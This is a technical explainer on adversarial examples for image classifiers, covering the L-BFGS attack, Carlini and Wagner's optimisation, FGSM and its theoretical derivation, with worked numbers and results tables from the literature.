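# The fast gradient sign method and its descendants: from L-BFGS to momentum attacks

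## What an adversarial example is and how an attack is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most of the research uses images. A person sees little or no difference between the altered image and the original, but a classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and they built such an image for every network and every image they tried. Attacks on learned systems existed before then. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, mention earlier work against a spam filter.

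Szegedy and colleagues found their examples with the L-BFGS attack, a slow numerical search. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the search with one quick step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Later methods in the family repeat that step, aim it at a chosen class or smooth its direction with momentum. All of them need the gradient of the model's loss with respect to its input.

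### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns one score per class. For a small greyscale picture of a digit, it might take 784 numbers and return ten. It computes the scores through layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training.

Nearly all the images come from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Batra, *Deep Learning*). ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on its validation set of 50,000 images.

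The classifier's raw scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class. It is near zero when that probability is near one, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero.

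In *Deep Learning*, a Georgia Tech course, Xu works through an example with three classes. The logits are 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. Their exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. If the picture shows a cat, the classifier is wrong and the loss is −ln 0.13, about 2.04. If it shows a car, the classifier is right and the loss is −ln 0.87, about 0.14. An attacker who starts from the car picture tries to raise the loss from 0.14 by changing pixels.

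Training and attacking pose nearly the same problem with different things held fixed, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set out. Training takes the images as given and changes the weights θ to make the loss small. An attack takes the weights as given and changes the image to make the loss large:

training: minimise over θ: loss(θ, x, y)

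attack: maximise over δ: loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ small

Here x is the image, y its true label and δ the perturbation, meaning the change that the attacker adds.

Backpropagation computes the gradient in both cases. It applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, finding how the loss changes with each logit, how each logit changes with the outputs of the previous layer, and so on through the network. Training uses only the derivatives with respect to the weights. The attacker continues the calculation to the pixels to get the input gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.

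With a softmax and cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is that class's probability, minus 1 if the class is the true one. For the car picture, this gives 0.13 for cat, −0.13 for car and roughly zero for frog. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the cat logit at a rate of 2 and lowers the car logit at a rate of 1. The pixel's entry in the input gradient is 0.13 × 2 + (−0.13) × (−1) = 0.39. The entry is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Gradient attacks need little compute because one forward and one backward pass through the network give the entries for all the pixels at once.

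### How big a change is

Most papers on these attacks use one of two norms to measure how small a change to an image is. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a three-pixel image from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 to 0.26, 0.47 and 0.92. The changes are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.02, so the L∞ norm is 0.06 and the L2 norm is √(0.06² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.07.

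If the attacker had moved all three pixels by 0.06, the L∞ norm would still be 0.06, but the L2 norm would be about 0.10. When n pixels all move by the same amount, the L2 norm is √n times the L∞ norm. This matters for FGSM, which moves practically every pixel by the full allowance. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an L∞ change of 0.25 can have an L2 norm of up to 0.25 × √784 = 7. For comparison, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) report in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9.

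Szegedy and colleagues used a third measure, which is easy to mistake for L2. They divided the sum of squared changes by the number of pixels before taking the square root, so their MNIST figures are 28 times smaller than the L2 norm. An average distortion of 0.058 in their results corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.6.

None of these numbers measures what a person would notice, and Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric does so perfectly. The effect of a given distance also depends on the dataset. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read an MNIST digit after an L∞ change of 0.3, while a change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

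The largest perturbation that an attack may use is its budget, written ε. Papers state it on two scales, and this causes a lot of avoidable confusion. Image files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many programs rescale that range to 0–1. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, always use the first scale, and Carlini and Wagner use the second. To convert, divide by 255:

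| ε on the 0–255 scale | ε on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.031 |
| 16 | 0.063 |
| 32 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.25 |

A budget below 1 may still use a scale other than 0–1. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the ImageNet network GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, which they explained was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion to real numbers. On the 0–1 scale, that step would be 0.004. Their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to data they had preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so dividing or multiplying by 255 does not recover the change in the original pixels.

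### Two ways to pose the problem

An attacker can fix the budget and do as much damage as possible within it, or insist on a wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces one. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write the two problems as follows, with x′ for the altered image:

fixed budget: maximise loss(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

smallest perturbation: minimise ‖x′ − x‖, subject to the classifier getting x′ wrong

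FGSM and its iterative and momentum variants address the fixed-budget problem. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) classifies the L-BFGS attack and Carlini and Wagner's attack as addressing the smallest-perturbation problem. Neither problem can usually be solved exactly, so every attack is an approximation. When an attack fails on an image, a better attack might still succeed within the same budget.

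Success rates from the two kinds of attack are not directly comparable. Suppose a smallest-perturbation attack runs on five images and finds changes of L∞ size 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12. Its success rate is 100%, because its perturbations have no size limit. An equally good attack with a fixed budget of ε = 0.04 would succeed only on the first three images, for a success rate of 60%. Comparing average perturbation sizes is also unfair, because FGSM uses its whole budget even on the image where 0.01 would have been enough.

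Carlini and colleagues therefore advise reporting distance rather than success rate for any attack without a cap. The alternative is to impose a cap afterwards, as *σ-zero* (2024) does for its own smallest-perturbation attack by counting every result above the budget as a failure. Dong and colleagues plot success rate against budget as a curve. For a smallest-perturbation attack, they count how many results fall under each value of ε. For a fixed-budget attack, they search for the lowest ε that works on each image. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) note that the median perturbation size is the budget at which half the attacks succeed, so it is one point on that curve.

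The curve is clearly better than a single number, but Dong and colleagues find the lowest successful ε by binary search, which assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at any larger one. This isn't always true of one-step attacks. In one of Kurakin and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ImageNet network correctly classified 27.2% of the attacked images at ε = 8 and 29.5% at ε = 16, so doubling the budget made the attack slightly less effective.

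### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack uses the weights and gradients of the target model. A transfer attack does not need them, because the attacker builds the example on another model, the source, and then tries it on the target. This works because different models often misclassify the same altered picture in the same way. Other attacks query the target many times and use its outputs to build the example, but the FGSM family does not need these queries.

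An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one class that the attacker chose in advance, which is normally harder. The difference is large on ImageNet because its 1,000 classes include near-duplicates. Wiyatno and colleagues give the example of an untargeted attack that succeeds by making a model confuse Siberian huskies with Alaskan malamutes, an error hardly anyone would care about. The difficulty of a targeted attack also depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner report separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

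The attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes together make up the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns against comparing success rates directly across threat models. For example, the success rate of a white-box untargeted attack is not directly comparable to that of a targeted transfer attack.

### Success rates and transfer rates

Even within one threat model, papers compute success rates over different sets of images. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted success rate only over images that the classifier originally got right. For targeted attacks, they use all the images and count those classified as the chosen class. Other papers give the error rate on all the altered images, which includes mistakes the classifier would have made anyway. Suppose a classifier gets 780 of 1,000 clean images right and an attack turns 546 of those wrong. The success rate is 546/780,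 or 70%. If the other 220 images stay wrong, the error rate is 77%, and those images account for 22 of the 77 percentage points.

Transfer rates have the same problem, and it is worse because two models are involved. Kurakin and colleagues measured transfer both ways between two copies of Inception v3, an ImageNet network, which differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Each test began with 1,000 images and ε = 16. For the prefiltered rate, they kept only the images that the source classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered, then measured the share that the target also got wrong. This corresponds to an attacker who checks each example on the source model before using it. For the unfiltered rate, they altered every image and recorded the target's error rate on all of them.

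| Attack on the source | Prefiltered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 56% | 52% |
| Repeated FGSM (I-FGSM) | 46% | 51% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 13% | 32% |

FGSM leads its repeated form by ten points in one column and one point in the other. FGSM's figure drops without the filter because the attack often fails on the source, and those failures stay in the batch. The least-likely-class attack fooled the source almost every time, so there were few failures to filter out. The filter mainly removed the roughly 22% of images that the source misclassified when clean. If the second copy also misclassifies those, the expected unfiltered error is 22% plus 13% of the remaining 78%, or 32%. Most of that 32% therefore probably reflects ordinary mistakes rather than transfer.

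In the table, an answer is correct only if the true class comes first. ImageNet papers often also report a top-5 figure, for which the true class can be anywhere among the five most probable. Under that rule, the prefiltered rate falls only from 56% to 50% for FGSM, but from 46% to 15% for repeated FGSM.

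## Finding the first examples by optimisation with L-BFGS

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first work on attacking learned classifiers to 2004, when researchers began to study how spammers could get past linear filters. A linear filter gives each word a fixed weight, so a spammer only has to change the words with the largest weights. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli say the rate was so low because the attack suited linear classifiers and nobody had yet tried one designed for nonlinear models.

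### Gradient descent on the input

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) describes a fixed-budget attack on a classifier whose score g(x) is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious file and repeatedly moves its features a fixed distance in the direction that lowers g fastest. If a step goes beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker projects the modified features back to the limit. The paper uses plain gradient descent but mentions L-BFGS as another way to solve the problem.

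Biggio and colleagues first tried the attack on MNIST, altering a "3" until a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest margin it can, labelled it a "7". The altered digit barely resembled a 7. Biggio and Roli later described these altered digits as the first MNIST adversarial examples against nonlinear learning algorithms, but the classifier they were tested on was linear. The nonlinear targets were PDF malware detectors that counted keywords. Removing a keyword can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding five to ten was enough to get nearly every file past a linear detector.

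Neural networks seemed much more robust, mainly because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewarded similarity to known legitimate files. This gave the descent a direction to follow, and the networks became easier to evade.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to see changes to the object or its background, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

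### The L-BFGS attack

Szegedy and colleagues start from an image x with m pixel values and choose a wrong class l. They then look for the shortest perturbation r that produces that class:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first constraint is the difficult one. The classifier f either outputs l or it doesn't, so the constraint has no gradient to tell an optimiser which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with the loss for class l, which falls smoothly as the classifier becomes more confident in l:

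minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The constant c sets how heavily the objective penalises changes to the image. If c is very large, the best choice is to change nothing. If it is very small, the optimiser makes the classifier highly confident in l, even if that requires a large change. The attacker wants the largest c for which the classifier still outputs l.

The published descriptions are confusing here. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the *minimum* c, which only makes sense if c multiplies the loss. Wiyatno and colleagues give the formula with c on the size term too, and describe raising c until the attack succeeds, which has the same problem. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, re-implemented the attack with the constant, C, on the loss. The attacker then wants the lowest C that works. Their procedure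 is:

1. Start with a tiny C and run L-BFGS to minimise the combined objective.
2. If the classifier does not output l, double C and run L-BFGS again. Repeat until it does.
3. Take zero as the lower bound on C and the successful value as the upper bound. Run L-BFGS with C halfway between them.
4. If the attack succeeds, save the perturbation and make the midpoint the new upper bound. If it fails, make the midpoint the new lower bound.
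5. Repeat until the bounds nearly meet, then return the last successful perturbation.

A made-up example with two classes shows why the search over C is necessary. Suppose the target's logit starts 2 below the true class's, and a perturbation of length r in the best direction raises it by 10r relative to the true class's. The label changes at r = 0.2. The optimiser minimises r² + C·ln(1 + e^(2 − 10r)). With C = 1 it returns r = 0.44, which changes the label but is more than twice as long as necessary. C = 0.1 gives r = 0.22, which also succeeds, and C = 0.05 gives r = 0.15, which fails. Bisection between C = 0.05 and C = 0.1 converges to C = 0.08 and r = 0.2.

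### What the optimiser does, and what it costs

L-BFGS stands for limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno, after the four people who devised the underlying method. In plain gradient descent, the gradient gives the downhill direction, but the step length has to be guessed. L-BFGS estimates the step length from how the gradient changed over earlier steps. In one dimension, suppose the slope is −10 at one point and −6 after a step of 0.2. The slope is rising by 20 per unit, so it should reach zero after another 0.3, where the objective is at its minimum.

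The full table of curvatures has one entry for every pair of pixel values. Tabacof and Valle attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network with 146,523 input values, so the table would have about 21 billion entries. L-BFGS stores only the most recent steps and the corresponding gradient changes, and computes the next direction from those. Tabacof and Valle kept 15 steps and their gradient changes, about 4.4 million numbers in total, and allowed up to 150 iterations per run.

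The box constraint, x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m, keeps the perturbed image valid. For example, adding 0.05 to a pixel at 0.98 would make it brighter than white, and clipping it to 1 afterwards might undo the attack. Box-constrained L-BFGS holds the pixel at its limit and adjusts the others to compensate. This matters a lot on MNIST, where most background pixels are exactly 0 and can only get brighter.

Szegedy and colleagues note that their penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, or shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss has many dips, and L-BFGS can settle in one that isn't the deepest. The size of the perturbation it returns is therefore an upper bound on the size of the smallest one.

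The attack is also slow, because every value of C needs its own optimisation. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) compared its running time on a laptop with those of FGSM and their own attack. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to the nearest decision boundary and repeats until the label changes. The perturbation sizes below are the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image.

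| Network | L-BFGS time | DeepFool time | FGSM time | L-BFGS size | DeepFool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | over 4 s | 0.11 s | 0.02 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | over 2 s | 0.05 s | 0.01 s | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | over 50 s | 1.1 s | 0.18 s | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | over 7 s | 0.22 s | 0.05 s | 0.039 | 0.030 |

FGSM was at least 140 times faster than L-BFGS on every network. DeepFool was also much faster, and its perturbations were slightly smaller, which suggests that L-BFGS was not finding the true minimum. Some of DeepFool's advantage may come from the fact that it can pick whichever wrong class is nearest. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give no L-BFGS figures for ImageNet.

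### Results on ImageNet and MNIST

The best-known images from Szegedy and colleagues are ImageNet pictures that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, classified correctly until the attack made it label all of them "ostrich". The root-mean-square distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, so a typical pixel value changed by about 1.7 on the 0–255 scale. They chose the displayed images at random. They also made a car detector miss cars, using a detector built on features from QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on unlabelled YouTube images.

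The MNIST experiments are more informative because they compare several classifiers. Three were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two had two hidden layers each, and their names give the number of units in each layer. The last was a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Szegedy and colleagues attacked each classifier until its accuracy on the training images was zero, then tested the others on the same altered images. Each cell in the table gives the error rate of the classifier named at the top of the column.

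| Images | Linear, decay 0.0001 | Linear, decay 0.01 | Linear, decay 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% | 0 |
| Made for linear, decay 0.0001 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.062 |
| Made for linear, decay 0.01 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% | 0.1 |
| Made for linear, decay 1 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% | 0.14 |
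| Made for 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% | 0.058 |
| Made for 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.065 |
| Made for autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% | 0.086 |
| Random Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 0.1 |
| Random Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% | 0.3 |

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected accuracy, although it was larger than most of the adversarial perturbations. At a standard deviation of 1, which makes the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

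The transfer results are weaker than they first appear. The linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay has a 21.1% error on images made for the 100-100-10 network, which is no higher than its error on clean images. The clearest transfer between networks that make no errors on clean images is 20.3%, from 200-200-10 to 100-100-10, and the rate in the reverse direction is only 6.6%. The examples that transfer best were made for the same linear classifier, and they have more than twice the distortion of those made for the hidden-layer networks. That classifier was the hardest to fool, but it got 20% of clean test digits wrong.

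*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, a 2024 dissertation, repeated the attack with modern software. On a 200-200-10 MNIST network, the average distortion over 900 examples was 0.089, compared with 0.065 in the original experiment. On VGG16, an ImageNet network from 2014, it was 0.0107 over 112 examples. The dissertation reproduced the main result, including the much smaller distortions on ImageNet. The exact figures are harder to compare because they depend on the trained network, the choice of target classes and how well the optimiser works.

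### Networks trained on different images

The MNIST classifiers above all learned from the same images, so they may have shared errors that came from those images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A (100-100-10) and B (123-456-10) on the first half, and network C (100-100-10) on the second. Each network misclassified about 2% of the clean test images. The researchers then altered the test images for each network in turn and tested the other two on them.

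They also ran the test with amplified examples, keeping the direction of each perturbation but raising its distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1. The paper calls this a 40% increase, but it is closer to two thirds. Each cell gives the error rate on the original examples, followed by the rate on the amplified ones.

| Examples made for | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (first half) | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
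| B (first half) | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| C (second half) | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

Without amplification, few examples transferred to a network trained on the other half of the data. This is to be expected, because a search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the source network's decision boundary, and a network with a slightly different boundary can still classify the example correctly. Amplifying the perturbations made many more examples transfer, while noise of the same size had almost no effect.

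Sharing training images seems to have mattered more than sharing an architecture. Amplified examples made for A fooled B 98% of the time and C 43% of the time. B had the same training images as A but a different architecture, while C had the same architecture but different images. Even 43% is far above the 2.7% from noise, so the weakness cannot just be an accident of one training set. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that training on adversarial examples might help, and an early trial on MNIST supported this.

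### The pocket conjecture

Szegedy and colleagues suggested a possible explanation for how a network can generalise well to new images when almost every one of them has a misclassified image right next to it. Adversarial examples may lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable, so that a test set almost never contains one, yet dense, so that there is one near almost every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on a line, even though a point picked at random is almost certain not to be rational. They said that they did not have a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

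Szegedy and colleagues also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The bounds for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, so in principle a tiny change to the pixels could become an enormous change at the output. They point out that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not prove that any exist.

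The conjecture explains why optimisation always found an example and random noise hardly ever did. But the comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally correct, because a network's scores change continuously with the pixels. If the wrong class is clearly ahead for one image, it is also ahead for every image close enough to it, so each such adversarial example lies in a region with some volume.

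Tabacof and Valle tried to find out how large these regions are. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two on MNIST and one on ImageNet, and added random noise to each image 100 times. Moving every image out of its adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had put it there, especially on ImageNet. This suggests that the regions are not isolated points, although the correctly classified originals were even more robust to noise. By then Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a different explanation, based on the networks' linearity, which largely replaced the one based on pockets.

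### Carlini and Wagner's version

Carlini and Wagner went back to the optimisation problem in 2016 and rebuilt most of it. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

where δ is the perturbation, Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, t is the target class and κ is a confidence setting, normally zero. The main change is that f uses logits where Szegedy and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss. If the leading class has a logit of 5.1 and the target has 3.2, f is 1.9. Once the target draws level, f is zero and the optimiser has no reason to do anything except shrink the perturbation.

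Carlini and Wagner chose this function by comparing seven candidates on 1,000 MNIST cases. For randomly chosen targets, the logit version and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, with an average perturbation L2 norm of 3.47 for the logit version and 4.35 for cross-entropy. They call cross-entropy the worst performer, but their table doesn't really support this, since three of the other candidates failed on roughly half the cases.

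Carlini and Wagner explain the differences through the constant c. If the objective is based on the target's probability, c has to be huge before the optimiser will move from the clean image, because the probability there is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes. Closer to the boundary the gradient grows rapidly, and the same c leaves the size of the perturbation with almost no weight. For one such objective, the search settled on an average c of a million. Logits change at a steadier rate, so a single c can work throughout. Carlini and Wagner apply the same argument to cross-entropy, but it is less convincing there, because the derivative of that loss with respect to the target's logit, which is the target's probability minus 1, is largest in size when the probability is near zero.

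They also replaced the box constraint with a change of variables. They wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1. This let them use an optimiser that doesn't support box constraints, and they chose Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good examples but took longer. To choose c, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps in each. They also restarted from random points near the image to avoid poor local minima.

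The strongest evidence that the objective mattered more than the optimiser comes from defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. At test time the second network's logits are so large that its softmax outputs round to exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. L-BFGS with the original loss therefore stops without making progress. When Carlini and Wagner gave L-BFGS their logit objective instead, it found adversarial examples again. The original attack had failed for much the same reason as the 2013 attack on PDF detectors.

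On ordinary networks with random targets, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation norm of 1.76 on MNIST, 0.33 on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about half a step on the 0–255 scale, small enough that rounding pixels to whole numbers can break an attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images before counting successes and, where necessary, adjusted individual pixels to make the attack work again. They also made an L∞ version, which penalises every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold, and a version that minimises the number of altered pixels.

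Biggio and Roli object to using minimal perturbations to test security. They argue that a real attacker with some room to alter the input would use all of it to make the classifier confidently wrong, rather than stop at the decision boundary. The amplified MNIST examples support this argument. Carlini and Wagner's attack can address the objection through its parameter κ. Setting κ to 20 makes the optimiser continue until the target class's logit exceeds the next highest by 20.

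The main drawback of Carlini and Wagner's attack is the number of steps it needs. When Cinà and colleagues limited every attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes, they had to cut the step counts in most implementations of it. The attack did not make the top five for L2 on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. DDN came first on both. It is a later attack that looks for the smallest perturbation and sets the size of each step independently of the size of the gradient. These rankings reflect efficiency more than what the older attack can eventually find, because 2,000 passes allow about 1,000 steps, while Carlini and Wagner's original search used 200,000.

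## The theory behind the one-step attacks

Carlini and Wagner's search computes up to 200,000 gradients for each image, while FGSM computes one. A single gradient is enough because FGSM treats the loss as linear around the clean image, and a simple formula gives the best permitted step for a linear loss.

### Deriving the steps

Let g be the input gradient at the clean image x, and let η be the perturbation. For small changes,

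loss(x + η) ≈ loss(x) + gᵀη

The term gᵀη multiplies each pixel's change by that pixel's entry in g and adds up the products. The attacker cannot do anything about loss(x), which leaves this problem:

maximise gᵀη, subject to ‖η‖ ≤ ε

The answer depends on the norm. Under L∞, each pixel can change by up to ε whatever happens to the others, so the attacker can treat the pixels one at a time. If a pixel's gradient entry is positive, the attacker brightens it by ε, and if the entry is negative, darkens it by ε. The result is FGSM:

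η = ε·sign(g), with a gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

Under L2, the pixels share one budget, so moving one of them further leaves less for the rest. The dot product gᵀη equals ‖g‖₂‖η‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when they point the same way, so the best step follows the gradient itself. This is the fast gradient method (FGM):

η = ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂

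An L1 constraint limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes to ε. In the linear approximation, a unit of change raises the loss most at the pixel whose gradient entry is largest in absolute value, so the attacker puts the whole change there and raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived all three steps from one formula. For a limit on the p-norm, the best step is

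η = ε·sign(g)·(|g|/‖g‖q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

with the power applied pixel by pixel. The gain is ε‖g‖q, and the q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. At p = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula gives FGM. As p goes to infinity the exponent goes to 0, every pixel's factor becomes 1 and only the sign remains. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, which wipes out every entry except the largest. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, obtained the same three special cases. Both papers print an L1 step that ignores the case where the largest entry is negative and the attacker has to darken the pixel.

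Take a three-pixel image with g = (3, −4, 0):

| Step | η | Largest change | L2 length | Total change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.141 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| Raw gradient, same largest change | (0.075, −0.1, 0) | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Raw gradient, same L2 length | (0.085, −0.113, 0) | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.198 | 0.707 |
| One pixel, same total change | (0, −0.2, 0) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 |

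With a limit of 0.1 on each pixel, the sign step gains 0.700 and the raw gradient 0.625. If the limit is instead the sign step's L2 length, the raw gradient gains slightly more, but only by changing one pixel by more than 0.1. The sign step is best under the L∞ norm and the raw gradient is best under the L2 norm, so which one is stronger depends on the norm chosen.

The differences are small here because the two non-zero entries are similar, but they can be much larger on a real image. ImageNet networks commonly take inputs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. If the gradient's entries followed a bell curve, the largest would be about 4.6 standard deviations from zero, while the average size would be 0.8. Under an L∞ limit, the raw gradient would then gain only about 27% as much as the sign step, because one extreme pixel reaches the limit while most pixels barely change.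 Under an L2 limit, the sign step would still gain 80% as much as the raw gradient. That would fall to about 10% if 1% of the pixels had equally large entries and the rest were close to zero.

Huang and colleagues compared their L2 step with FGSM's sign step on LeNet, a small convolutional network with 99.1% validation accuracy on MNIST. At equal L2 lengths of up to 4, the L2 step reduced accuracy significantly more. They concluded that their method was more effective than FGSM, but they measured both attacks in the L2 norm, for which theirs is optimal.

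### Logistic regression, where FGSM is exact

For most models, the effectiveness of the step depends on how closely a linear function approximates the loss. Logistic regression is an exception. It separates two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by computing a score z = wᵀx + b, where w is a weight vector and b is a constant. The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)).

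This loss rises whenever yz falls, and a perturbation changes z by exactly wᵀη. The attacker therefore has to make y·wᵀη as negative as possible. Under an L∞ limit, the best choice is η = −ε·y·sign(w), which lowers yz by ε‖w‖₁. The input gradient is −y·w times a positive number, so its sign is −y·sign(w) and FGSM takes precisely this step. The worst possible loss within the budget is

ln(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − yz))

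Goodfellow and colleagues print a version in which y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁. This must be a slip, because for y = −1 the attack would lower the loss.

Suppose a model with weights ‖w‖₁ = 20 gives an image yz = 2, which is 88% confidence in the right class. An attack with ε = 0.25 lowers yz by 0.25 × 20 = 5, to −3, and the confidence drops to 5%. Clipping pixels to the range 0–1 afterwards may weaken the attack, but no image within both the ε limit and the pixel range has a lower yz, since each pixel contributes to the score separately.

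Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. The sign of the gradient depends only on the weights w and the label, so the attacker adds the same pattern to every 3 and its negative to every 7.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) proves that the worst-case perturbation can be found exactly for any convex loss of a linear model's output, not only the logistic loss, and under any norm. The perturbation η affects the output only through wᵀη, which can lie anywhere between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* is the dual norm. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the attacker only has to check two values. Lyu and colleagues had thought an exact answer was hard to find even for linear regression, but their version allowed several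 outputs.

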